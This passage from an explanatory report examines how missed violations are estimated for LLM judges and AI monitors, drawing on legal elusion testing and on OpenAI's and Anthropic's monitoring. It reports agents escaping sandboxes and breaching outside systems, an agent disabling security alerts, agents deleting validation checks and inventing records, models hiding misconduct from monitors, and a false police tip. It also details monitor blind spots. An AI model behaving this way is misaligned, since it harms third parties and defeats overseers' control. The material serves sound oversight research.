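Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge misses more problems as the evidence spreads over more turns. They support this with ratings such as "medium" and "very low", which they assigned by judgment rather than measurement. The 114 notes about confirmations and carts suggest that the judge could detect at least some of these problems. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence of the faults in the rubric and the gate than of what reading across turns would add.

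All three authors work at Lumivate and studied their own system. This let them see in the code that the gate ignored the scores, and the result is unfavorable to their product. But a single analyst established the 23 defects, and all the conversations concern one brand. The simulation also deliberately included many complicated orders, so the gate and judge might miss a smaller share of problems in ordinary customer traffic.

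### Correcting the violation rate for missed and false flags

If an organisation knows its flagging model's recall and specificity, it can estimate how common violations really are from the share of transcripts flagged. Epidemiologists do this with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by adding up the true and false flags:

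share flagged = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the model had a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, and it flagged 17.08% of the transcripts. The correction gives 0.0108 / 0.54, or 2%, which is the true prevalence.

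When violations are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. Mohl and colleagues' confidence interval for that specificity ran from 0.82 to 0.86. With the same flags, a specificity of 0.86 gives a prevalence of 5.5%, while 0.82 gives −1.8%, which is impossible and means that the assumed values don't fit the data.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating recall and specificity from cases labelled by people. There must be enough of them to keep the uncertainty small. In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of rapid tests were positive and the corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating specificity from only 32 uninfected people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes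 unstable when recall + specificity − 1 is small, as it is for a model that barely distinguishes violations from clean cases.

The ordering agent's gate is the extreme case because it flagged none of the 100 conversations. Its recall is therefore 0 and its specificity is 1, so the prevalence formula gives 0/0. Substituting a recall of 0.2 gives an estimated prevalence of 0, even though reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

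Zhang and colleagues conclude that no one can estimate the true violation rate from a gate that flags nothing without human labels. This is right if the gate's recall is zero or unknown. If the recall is known and well above zero, the absence of flags can rule out a high violation rate, as in Mohl and colleagues' calculation for clearing a benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for a gate that flags some conversations, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They offer this range only as an illustration, because they assumed the specificity and used a recall based on recurring problems instead of individual turns.

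### Planted errors with matched clean runs

Even recall measured on planted errors can overstate a model's ability to detect errors. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure for the agent. A script handled requests correctly, and a program then copied those runs and planted one error in each copy. In some copies, the agent refunds the right amount but never checks whether the customer is eligible, and the customer receives the same reply as in the original run.

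The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of error leave the reply unchanged, so this judge's input was the same with or without them. Its apparent recall on these errors was 34% to 76%, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

Mohammadi therefore measures

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

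A judge that flags 76 of 100 faulty runs and 76 of their clean originals has a recall of 0.76 and a paired discrimination of 0. In the table, the step-checking judge is the same language model, given every step and told to check each one. The rule-based checker is an ordinary program with eight rules.

| Planted error | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination | Rule-based checker: recall |
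|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the refund policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Used an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Skipped the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 | 100% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 | 0% |

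The reply-only judge's recall varied because it tended to flag some situations even when the agent had made no error. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order to a person. Error types planted mostly in refund cases therefore appeared easier to detect. When Mohammadi reran the judge on newer software, its recall on the four invisible types fell to between 20% and 26%, and its paired discrimination remained zero.

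Access to the steps was essential, but the instructions also mattered. A judge that saw every step scored 0.69 in paired discrimination on the four types when told to assess only the reply, and 1.00 when told to check each step.

The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. It caught a false offer of a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A majority vote of three judge runs tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the judge mostly missed the same promises each time.

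Mohammadi used small open models, and stronger ones may well catch more of the promises. But the zeros for the reply-only judge hold for any model, because no model can distinguish two identical inputs.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. In a separate test, a language model handled 60 requests itself, and the rule-based checker found problems in 13, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

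### A rule-based checker for clinical agents

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same method to agents that read laboratory results and order drugs and tests in a simulated health-record system. The test paired 416 faulty runs with 193 clean originals. Six language models judged each run, and a rule-based checker with access to the full health record checked patient identities, doses, required tests and reported values.

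| Planted error | Faulty runs | Rule-based checker | Majority of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
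| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Accepting a flag from either the checker or the majority of models raised recall to 97%. The gain was large because the checker and the models missed different errors. Combining only the six models helped much less, raising paired discrimination from 0.81 for the best model to about 0.85. For seven of the eight error types, either the checker or the models caught every planted error, so the dozen or so remaining misses must all have been misreported values. These misses made up about a fifth of all the planted misreported values.

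The models could barely detect misreported values without the health-record system's responses, because they had nothing to compare the values with. Showing them the agent's reasoning as well lowered paired discrimination for these errors by 0.18. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the model wrote that the value contradicted the record but still passed the run. The ordering agent's judge had likewise described a problem in its text that its verdict didn't reflect.

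The 97% figure does not measure false flags. Every clean original had to pass the rule-based checker before entering the test, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. For the best single model, Ghafouri estimates a precision of 25% when 1% of runs contain an error and 63% when 5% do.

### What a better rubric can repair

Adding a category to the rubric helps when someone already knows what kind of violation to look for. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical answers and found that the rubric score often did not change. When they added a criterion for each type of error, a model caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors. It also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended.

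For the ordering agent, new categories would give the 113 misfiled notes labels that fit, and the gate could then act on them. Zhang and colleagues expect this change to correct the labels but to recover few of the violations that span turns, though they have not tested it. New categories will also miss any type of violation that nobody has thought of, so finding those still requires open-ended searches and human reading.

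Violations that consist of something missing need a rubric that lists what should be present and checks for each item. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from clinical notes and asked language models to find the flawed notes. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete, the models flagged about 40% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of complete notes. Listing the facts from the consultation and checking the note for each one worked better. One version caught 37% of the flawed notes and flagged 6% of the complete ones.

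A transcript rubric should therefore use questions like "Did the agent get permission before uploading the file?" instead of "Did the agent leave anything out?" Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every skipped eligibility check, possibly because its instructions listed the required steps.

### When the model needs the whole conversation

No rubric can help if the evidence is outside the text that the model receives. Catching the violations involving the flat-white order, the dairy allergy and the skipped eligibility check requires access to earlier messages or tool calls.

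Models can miss violations even when they have the whole conversation. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, planted violations in 318 customer-service conversations and gave models the full text and all the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95%. The researchers had selected violations that another model failed to detect, so ordinary ones may be easier to catch. About 70% of GPT-5's misses came from matching the agent's message to the wrong rule. A company might reduce these mistakes by having the model check one rule at a time, though this would cost more.

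### What needs a different detector

A program detects violations better than a language model when a rule depends on exact values or the order of events. It could compare each confirmed price with the last one quoted, which would catch the flat-white error however many messages came between them. It would also keep working if the language model performed poorly on that type of case, while a second prompt to the same model might fail too.

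However, rules can be too rigid for real agents. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the refund steps to follow a fixed order. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the wrong thing, with no false alarms on the scripted clean runs. But when a language model acted as the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent had handed the case to a person more than once.

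Neither the rules nor the step-checking judge could reliably catch an invented promise. Splitting the reply into separate claims and looking for evidence for each is a more promising method. Farrow and colleagues tried this, using web searches, on medical answers with planted errors that had not changed the rubric score. It caught about 78% of the errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, though some of those answers may have contained real mistakes. None of these studies tested checking claims against an agent's tool results, which would be a narrower source than the web.

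For the invoice agent, a program could search every outgoing message for names from the customer database. It would find the three customers' names in the search query at message 188 without having to recognise the query as a disclosure. It would also flag the email to the accountant at message 63 if that email named any customers, and a language model or a reviewer would still have to find the user's permission in message 4.

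## How legal document review samples what was not flagged

A better rubric or a rule-based checker helps with kinds of violation that somebody has already seen go unflagged. Lawyers can estimate how much a review has missed without knowing what the missed items look like. In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Software picks out the emails likely to be relevant, lawyers check them, and somebody then reads a random sample of the rest. Evidence from legal review is indirect because emails are much shorter than agents' transcripts, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

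### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers had almost 40,000 documents in an IBM keyword-search system. They wrote requests for information, and paralegals kept searching until the lawyers stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

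To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron took random samples from parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a useful sample of the whole collection would have been too large to manage. The lawyers judged the samples thinking they were ordinary search results. Recall averaged 20% across 40 requests. This figure is an upper bound because the calculation leaves out relevant documents outside the sampled parts.

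Precision averaged 79%, which may explain the lawyers' confidence. Most of the documents they received were relevant, and nothing in those documents showed how many other relevant ones existed. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a later experiment in which people's estimates were even less accurate. Most thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, while average recall was 7%.

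### Software against manual review

Grossman and Cormack examined whether lawyers would do better by reading everything. They used data from a 2009 exercise run by NIST, the US standards institute, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Two teams used software to choose which documents people should read. Law students and professional reviewers judged samples of the same collection, and Grossman and Cormack used those judgements to estimate the results of a full manual review. Where a team disputed a reviewer's judgement, a senior lawyer decided.

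| Average over five requests | Software-assisted review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents people read | 1.9% | 100% |
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in recall could be. Manual recall ranged from 25% to 80%, depending on the request. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had rejected and considered only 4% of them debatable. For a request about destroying documents, one professional reviewer rejected an email whose sender planned to spend the morning shredding.

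Grossman and Cormack chose these two of the eleven teams because they thought them the most likely to beat manual review, and one team came from Cormack's own university. The study therefore shows what good software-assisted review could achieve, but it is weak evidence about the average product. But the manual reviewers had more detailed guidance than the teams, and their samples contained a larger share of relevant documents than the full collection. Both differences probably made manual review look better than it otherwise would have.

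### A judge accepts the method

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), US Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first court opinion to accept software of this kind. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Peck ruled that computer-assisted review was acceptable "in appropriate cases". The parties had already agreed that MSL could use it and were arguing about how, so he did not order anyone to use it.

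MSL had proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck rejected this limit because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents lay below it. The protocol he accepted had three stages:

1. Senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 documents, along with results from keyword searches, to train the software.
2. In each of seven further rounds, they would check at least 500 documents that the software had selected, with more rounds if its results had not settled down.
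3. They would then read a random 2,399 of the discarded documents to make sure that none was highly relevant.

MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it read in the last two stages, including irrelevant ones, unless the document was legally privileged. The plaintiffs still objected, but a district judge upheld Peck's orders two months later, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* (2012).

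### The elusion test

The last stage of MSL's protocol is an elusion test. Somebody reads a random sample of the discarded documents, which lawyers call the null set, and counts the relevant ones. The relevant share of the sample is an estimate of the null set's elusion rate, which gives

missed documents ≈ elusion rate × size of the null set

recall ≈ relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + missed documents)

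Suppose software flags 10,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers confirm that 6,000 of those are relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the other 90,000 and find 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, so the software missed about 900 relevant documents. Recall is therefore about 6,000 out of 6,900, or 87%.

The sample could easily have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents by chance instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is about 0.6% to 1.6%. That corresponds to roughly 500 to 1,500 missed documents and recall between about 80% and 92%.

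In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two that were relevant, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. That suggests about 490 missed documents, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800.

### When the sample contains nothing

An empty sample is reassuring only if it is large. As in the calculation for clearing a benchmark, if the elusion rate is *e* and the reader overlooks nothing, the chance of an empty sample of *n* documents is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that an empty sample leaves plausible, which is approximately

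highest plausible elusion rate ≈ 3 / *n*

A lawyer who samples 300 documents from the null set and finds none relevant can be 95% confident only that the elusion rate is below about 1%. A null set of 90,000 could therefore still contain up to about 900 relevant documents. In the MSL case, even if none of the 2,399 sampled documents had been relevant, up to about 3,700 of the three million documents could still have been.

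Lawyers can also choose the highest elusion rate they will tolerate and calculate the sample size from it. They then pass the review only if the sample contains nothing relevant. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) calls this an "accept-on-zero" test. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 documents.

### Why a low elusion rate can accompany poor recall

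An elusion rate of 1% sounds like a recall of 99%, but the two have different denominators. Recall depends on the number of relevant documents, while the elusion rate depends on the size of the null set, which is usually enormous. They are related by

elusion rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) / share of documents discarded

If 1% of a collection is relevant and the software discards everything, the elusion rate is 1% and recall is zero. In the earlier example of 10,000 AI transcripts, the flagging model missed 30% of the violations, yet its elusion rate was only 0.7%.

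The rate therefore has to be compared with how common relevant documents were in the first place. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* adds that the rate doesn't show whether the missed documents are important enough to justify more searching.

### A language model against 24 reviewers

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave LLP compared two ways of searching about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one, a language-model tool called aiR for Review classified every document. In the other, 24 people reviewed documents chosen by older software that learned from their decisions. An expert labelled a random sample of the whole collection without seeing either set of results.

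| | Language model | Reviewers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The reviewers' process missed more than a third of the relevant documents, although 97% of what it discarded was irrelevant. The language model found more of the relevant documents but also flagged more irrelevant ones, and the 18 hours don't include the time people would need to check its flags.

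The older software's elusion test had reported 100% recall because none of the documents it sampled was relevant. It sampled only documents that the software had never shown to a reviewer. Reviewers had seen most of the missing documents and wrongly rejected them. The software was also trained on these rejections, so it learned to rank similar documents lower.

The expert's labels were not a perfect standard either. Neil Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the expert labelled 73 of 1,000 documents relevant, then changed ten others to relevant after reading the language model's reasons for flagging them. If those changes were right, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents in the sample. But the model's reasons may have persuaded him without being correct, and no second expert checked. He also reconsidered only documents that he had rejected and the model had flagged, so the study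 could not reveal documents he had wrongly labelled relevant. With only 73 relevant documents, sampling error alone gives each recall figure a margin of roughly 7 to 11 percentage points.

### Errors by the people who read the sample

Mistakes in reading an elusion sample have a large effect because each sampled document represents many others, 60 in the example with 90,000 discarded documents. If the reader noticed only 60% of the relevant documents in that sample, the 15 they found would imply 25 in the sample and 1,500 in the null set. Recall would then be 80% instead of 87%.

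False alarms instead lower the recall estimate. If the sample contains 15 relevant documents and the reader finds them all but also wrongly marks 1% of the others, the count rises to about 30 and estimated recall falls to 77%. A second reader can correct false alarms by rechecking only the marked documents, but has to reread the whole sample to correct misses.

Reviewers are also likely to miss relevant documents in the sample, because these are rare and searchers tend to overlook rare targets. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewers may be biased when they know that every document they see has already been rejected. Blair and Maron avoided this by not telling the lawyers which documents came from the samples.

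Even careful readers disagree about what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite a study in which two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

### The dispute over validation

The article from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence, argues that sampling only the documents nobody reviewed is inadequate. It illustrates the problem with a hypothetical collection of five million documents:

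| | Reviewers called relevant | Reviewers called irrelevant | Nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sample only the last group and assume that the reviewers made no mistakes, recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. If they sample all three groups, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes that reviewers wrongly rejected a huge number of relevant documents, but the article also cites a 2024 study of a real review in which the simpler method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests.

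The main argument for elusion testing, the simpler method, is that it takes less work. The alternative is to label a random sample of the whole collection, which can take a lot of work when relevant documents are rare. JD Supra's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives an example in which such a sample would need between 9,500 and 38,000 documents, and recommends elusion testing instead.

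Sampling each group separately is a compromise, and Grossman set out the three-part version in a 2018 chicken price-fixing case while serving as a court-appointed special master. According to ACEDS, courts have since required it in lawsuits over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, in both cases rejecting a defendant's plan to test only unreviewed documents. The judge in the insulin case was reluctant to impose the other side's method but found that the defendant had not shown its own to be reliable.

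The disagreement is partly about what belongs in the null set. In *Deal Genius*, it also included documents that reviewers had read and rejected, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. An elusion test of that larger set can detect relevant documents that reviewers missed, which the test in the Redgrave study could not do.

Federal courts have seldom said what counts as a successful search, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. The Uber court, for instance, required the parties to disclose recall but set no minimum. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted that no legal authority had yet declared language models a reasonable way to decide which documents are relevant.

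### Deciding when to stop

Many reviews now have no fixed list of flags. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes software that can start from a short query or a single relevant document. The software ranks the collection, a person judges the documents it selects, and it uses those judgements to find more, until people have reviewed substantially all the relevant documents.

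That point is hard to recognise. According to ACEDS, a team may stop when the share of relevant documents among those it is shown drops substantially, and then validate the result. The drop could mean that few relevant documents remain, or only that few remain that resemble the ones already found. An elusion test can help to distinguish these cases, provided that the team doesn't repeat it until it passes. If the true elusion rate is exactly at the limit, a single accept-on-zero test has a 5% chance of passing, but ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

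Peck wrote that the decision to stop a review should depend on both its results and its cost, and that no lawyer could honestly certify a search of three million emails as complete. At MSL's estimate of $5 a document, reading all 90,000 discarded documents in the earlier example would cost $450,000, or $500 for each of the 900 that the software missed.

### Rarer violations and longer records

That trade-off is harder to accept for AI transcripts, because a single missed violation can be serious. The 900th email about a disputed contract may add little to the first 899, but an agent that leaks a password does the same damage no matter how many other violations the company has caught.

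Violations are also often rarer than relevant documents. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a violation, and a model flags 10,000 transcripts, including 60 of those 100. The other 40 are among the 90,000 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 1,500 unflagged transcripts has about an even chance of containing no violations. If it contains none, there could still be up to 180 missed violations, and recall could be as low as 25%. In the legal example, a sample of the same size put recall between 80% and 92%.

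To show that recall was at least 80%, the company would have to rule out more than 15 misses, which would take a sample of about 18,000 transcripts with no misses in it. Reading even 1,500 could be impractical. In the exercise that Grossman and Cormack studied, people using one team's software judged about 20 documents a minute once the software had started ranking documents for them. At that rate, 1,500 documents would take 75 minutes, whereas 1,500 research transcripts at four hours each would take about three working years.

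A company can make better use of its reading time by sampling more heavily from transcripts where violations are more likely or would be more harmful, such as those in which the agent had access to customer data. It would then have to reweight the results, as in the study of benchmark transcripts, and could also add planted violations to the sample.

The sample also has to include transcripts excluded at every stage. ACEDS gives the example of a keyword search with 50% recall followed by software with 70% recall, which together find only 35% of the relevant documents. If a company first selects transcripts by keyword and then has a model read them, a sample of the transcripts the model rejected won't contain any that the keyword search excluded.

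Unflagged passages in flagged transcripts need sampling too. The invoice agent's unflagged search at message 188 was in a transcript with two flags, so an elusion test that sampled only transcripts without flags could not have selected it.

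## How OpenAI and Anthropic look for violations their monitors missed

Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts can take people years. OpenAI instead has a language model read a random 5% of the activity that its cheapest monitor does not flag. Anthropic has searched old transcripts with new detectors. In September 2026, it discovered that more than two months earlier, one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

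### From a cheap screen to a person

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their restricted environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and described the new system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The table is based on two summaries of that post, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes*.

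| Layer | Who or what checks | Evidence examined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small, cheap classifiers | Patterns in the agent model's internal activity |
| 1 | A language model acting as reviewer | The agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Two investigating agents, one for security and one for alignment | The agent's available history, plus any code the investigator runs in isolation |
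| 3, for sensitive work only | A further automated investigation | The transcript compared with network logs and other outside records |

OpenAI tuned the probes for high recall and accepts the false alarms because later layers can dismiss them. The network logs in layer 3 don't depend on the agent's own account of its work, which can repeat the agent's mistakes.

OpenAI sends training runs for its most advanced models, and all internal use of its coding agent Codex, to the reviewer without running the probes first. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

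When paging is on, high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. But because of false alarms, OpenAI does not page people around the clock for every kind of activity. According to Diario TI, only alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts about other activity page them only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. False alarms can therefore delay the response to a correct flag, even when every automated layer has worked.

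### What the random 5% can show

Diario TI reports that OpenAI added the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The sample suits that purpose because the probes examine internal activity while the reviewer reads text, so the reviewer may recognise something the probes miss.

The sample is a less reliable measure of how much the probes miss. In a hypothetical million conversations, 1,000 contain a violation. The probes flag 100,000 conversations, including 900 of the 1,000 with violations, so their recall is 90%. The reviewer reads every flagged conversation and catches 720 of those 900, or 80%.

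The other 900,000 conversations contain 100 violations. A 5% sample of them has 45,000 conversations and, on average, five violations. These are probably harder to recognise than the ones the probes flagged, so suppose the reviewer catches 30% of them, or 1.5 on average. Each sampled conversation represents 20, so the estimate is 30 missed violations instead of 100. The probes' estimated recall is then 720 out of 750, or 96%.

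More generally, if the probes' true recall is *f*, and the reviewer catches a share *a* of the violations they flag and a share *b* of those they miss, then

estimated recall = *f·a* / (*f·a* + (1 − *f*)·*b*)

The estimate is right when *a* and *b* are equal, even if the reviewer is poor. It is too high when the reviewer does worse on what the probes miss than on what they catch. If *b* is zero, the estimate is 100%, however bad the probes are. Elusion tests in legal review have the same weakness, but the reviewer there is a lawyer, who doesn't share a training history with the software being tested.

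A larger sample would reduce the random error in this estimate, but the reviewer would still miss the same kinds of violations. It would also produce more false flags. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations, the sample in this example produces about 450 false flags and one or two real ones. The investigating agents have to tell them apart before a person sees any.

The sample will usually miss a rare violation, since one that happens only once has a 5% chance of being selected. If the probes always miss a type of violation, it has to occur 14 times before there is an even chance that the sample includes one, and 59 times before the chance reaches 95%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the violations it reads, it takes 28 and 119 occurrences to have the same chances of catching one. These odds are acceptable for a common fault such as exaggerated progress reports, but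 not for an agent that might do serious damage on its first attempt.

To measure how often the reviewer misses violations, people would have to read some of the conversations it cleared, or plant violations and count how many it catches. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than those built on two sister models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't estimate *a* or *b*.

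### Activity that no monitor read

Sampling also misses any activity that does not reach the first layer. The July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, so no sample could have included it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. If violations were as common in that traffic as in the rest, a reviewer with a recall of 0.80 on everything it read would have had an overall recall of 0.72, but an estimate based only on reviewed conversations would still have been 0.80.

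METR and Redwood tested the version in use until 21 July and did not assess the later expansion. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found. According to ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, monitoring now covers all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. To confirm that nothing is missing, OpenAI would need to compare the monitor's list of conversations with a separate record of everything its agents ran.

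### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also ran the recorded behaviour from the July incident through the strengthened system. In this test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

The result shows that the new system can recognise that incident, as any adequate system must. But OpenAI strengthened its monitors after studying the incident, so the replay resembles testing one of Mohl and colleagues' scanners on its development set. The replay also covers only one case and does not measure how many false alarms the same settings would raise in a normal week.

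An alert in a simulation also doesn't show that a person would have responded. The agents escaped during an evaluation, and under the paging limits that Diario TI describes, an evaluation alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could go unanswered for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is about twice the warning time in the replay. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

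A prospective test would freeze the monitors first, plant new violations at times the responders didn't know, and count both the misses and the false alarms. OpenAI has reported one live case that comes closer to this than the replay. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning. ANI reports that training of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The case shows that the whole process can work, from the monitor's flag to human review to a decision, but not how often it fails, because the company hears only about the cases it catches.

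### How flags affect decisions about training

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it tracks flags throughout reinforcement learning to spot new kinds of misconduct and old ones that return. The flags lead to investigations and help the company decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Flags from employees' use of its models serve a similar purpose. One investigation found that an agent had switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts.

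If flags become less frequent during a run, the model may be behaving better, or it may be misbehaving in ways the monitors don't detect. OpenAI's earlier research found that models penalised for revealing misconduct in their written reasoning could learn to hide it. To avoid this, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, and keeps the sample in training.

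Even with that precaution, future models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring depends on how well a model's reasoning and actions reveal its mistakes. Diario TI reports that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning shows. A reviewer that relies on that reasoning could catch a smaller share of violations even if its instructions stay the same.

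OpenAI lists other limits. Monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. When a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't learn what the model would have done next. Employees' work differs from customers' work, so a low flag rate inside the company may not mean a low rate among customers.

OpenAI uses auditing agents to look for failures that ordinary use rarely produces. The agents change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves, and they have found models deleting validation checks and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models. Auditing with these agents is a good way to discover that a violation is possible, but they choose conditions likely to produce it, so their results don't measure how often it happens in real work.

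### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 transcripts. The review found unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, the earliest incidents occurred in April, at least twelve weeks before the review began.

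Anthropic then widened the search by running automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, on cybersecurity and other subjects. In tests that used its own isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none of these had compromised an outside system.

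The much larger search covered 481 million transcripts and looked for any sign that a model had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. Misses that cluster like this are hard to find by sampling evenly, because a sample could cover every other partner thoroughly and include none of the misses.

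These searches were for cases where models had escaped closed environments. Soon afterwards, Anthropic found misconduct in a test that intentionally allowed open internet access.

### Why the false tip took 72 days to find

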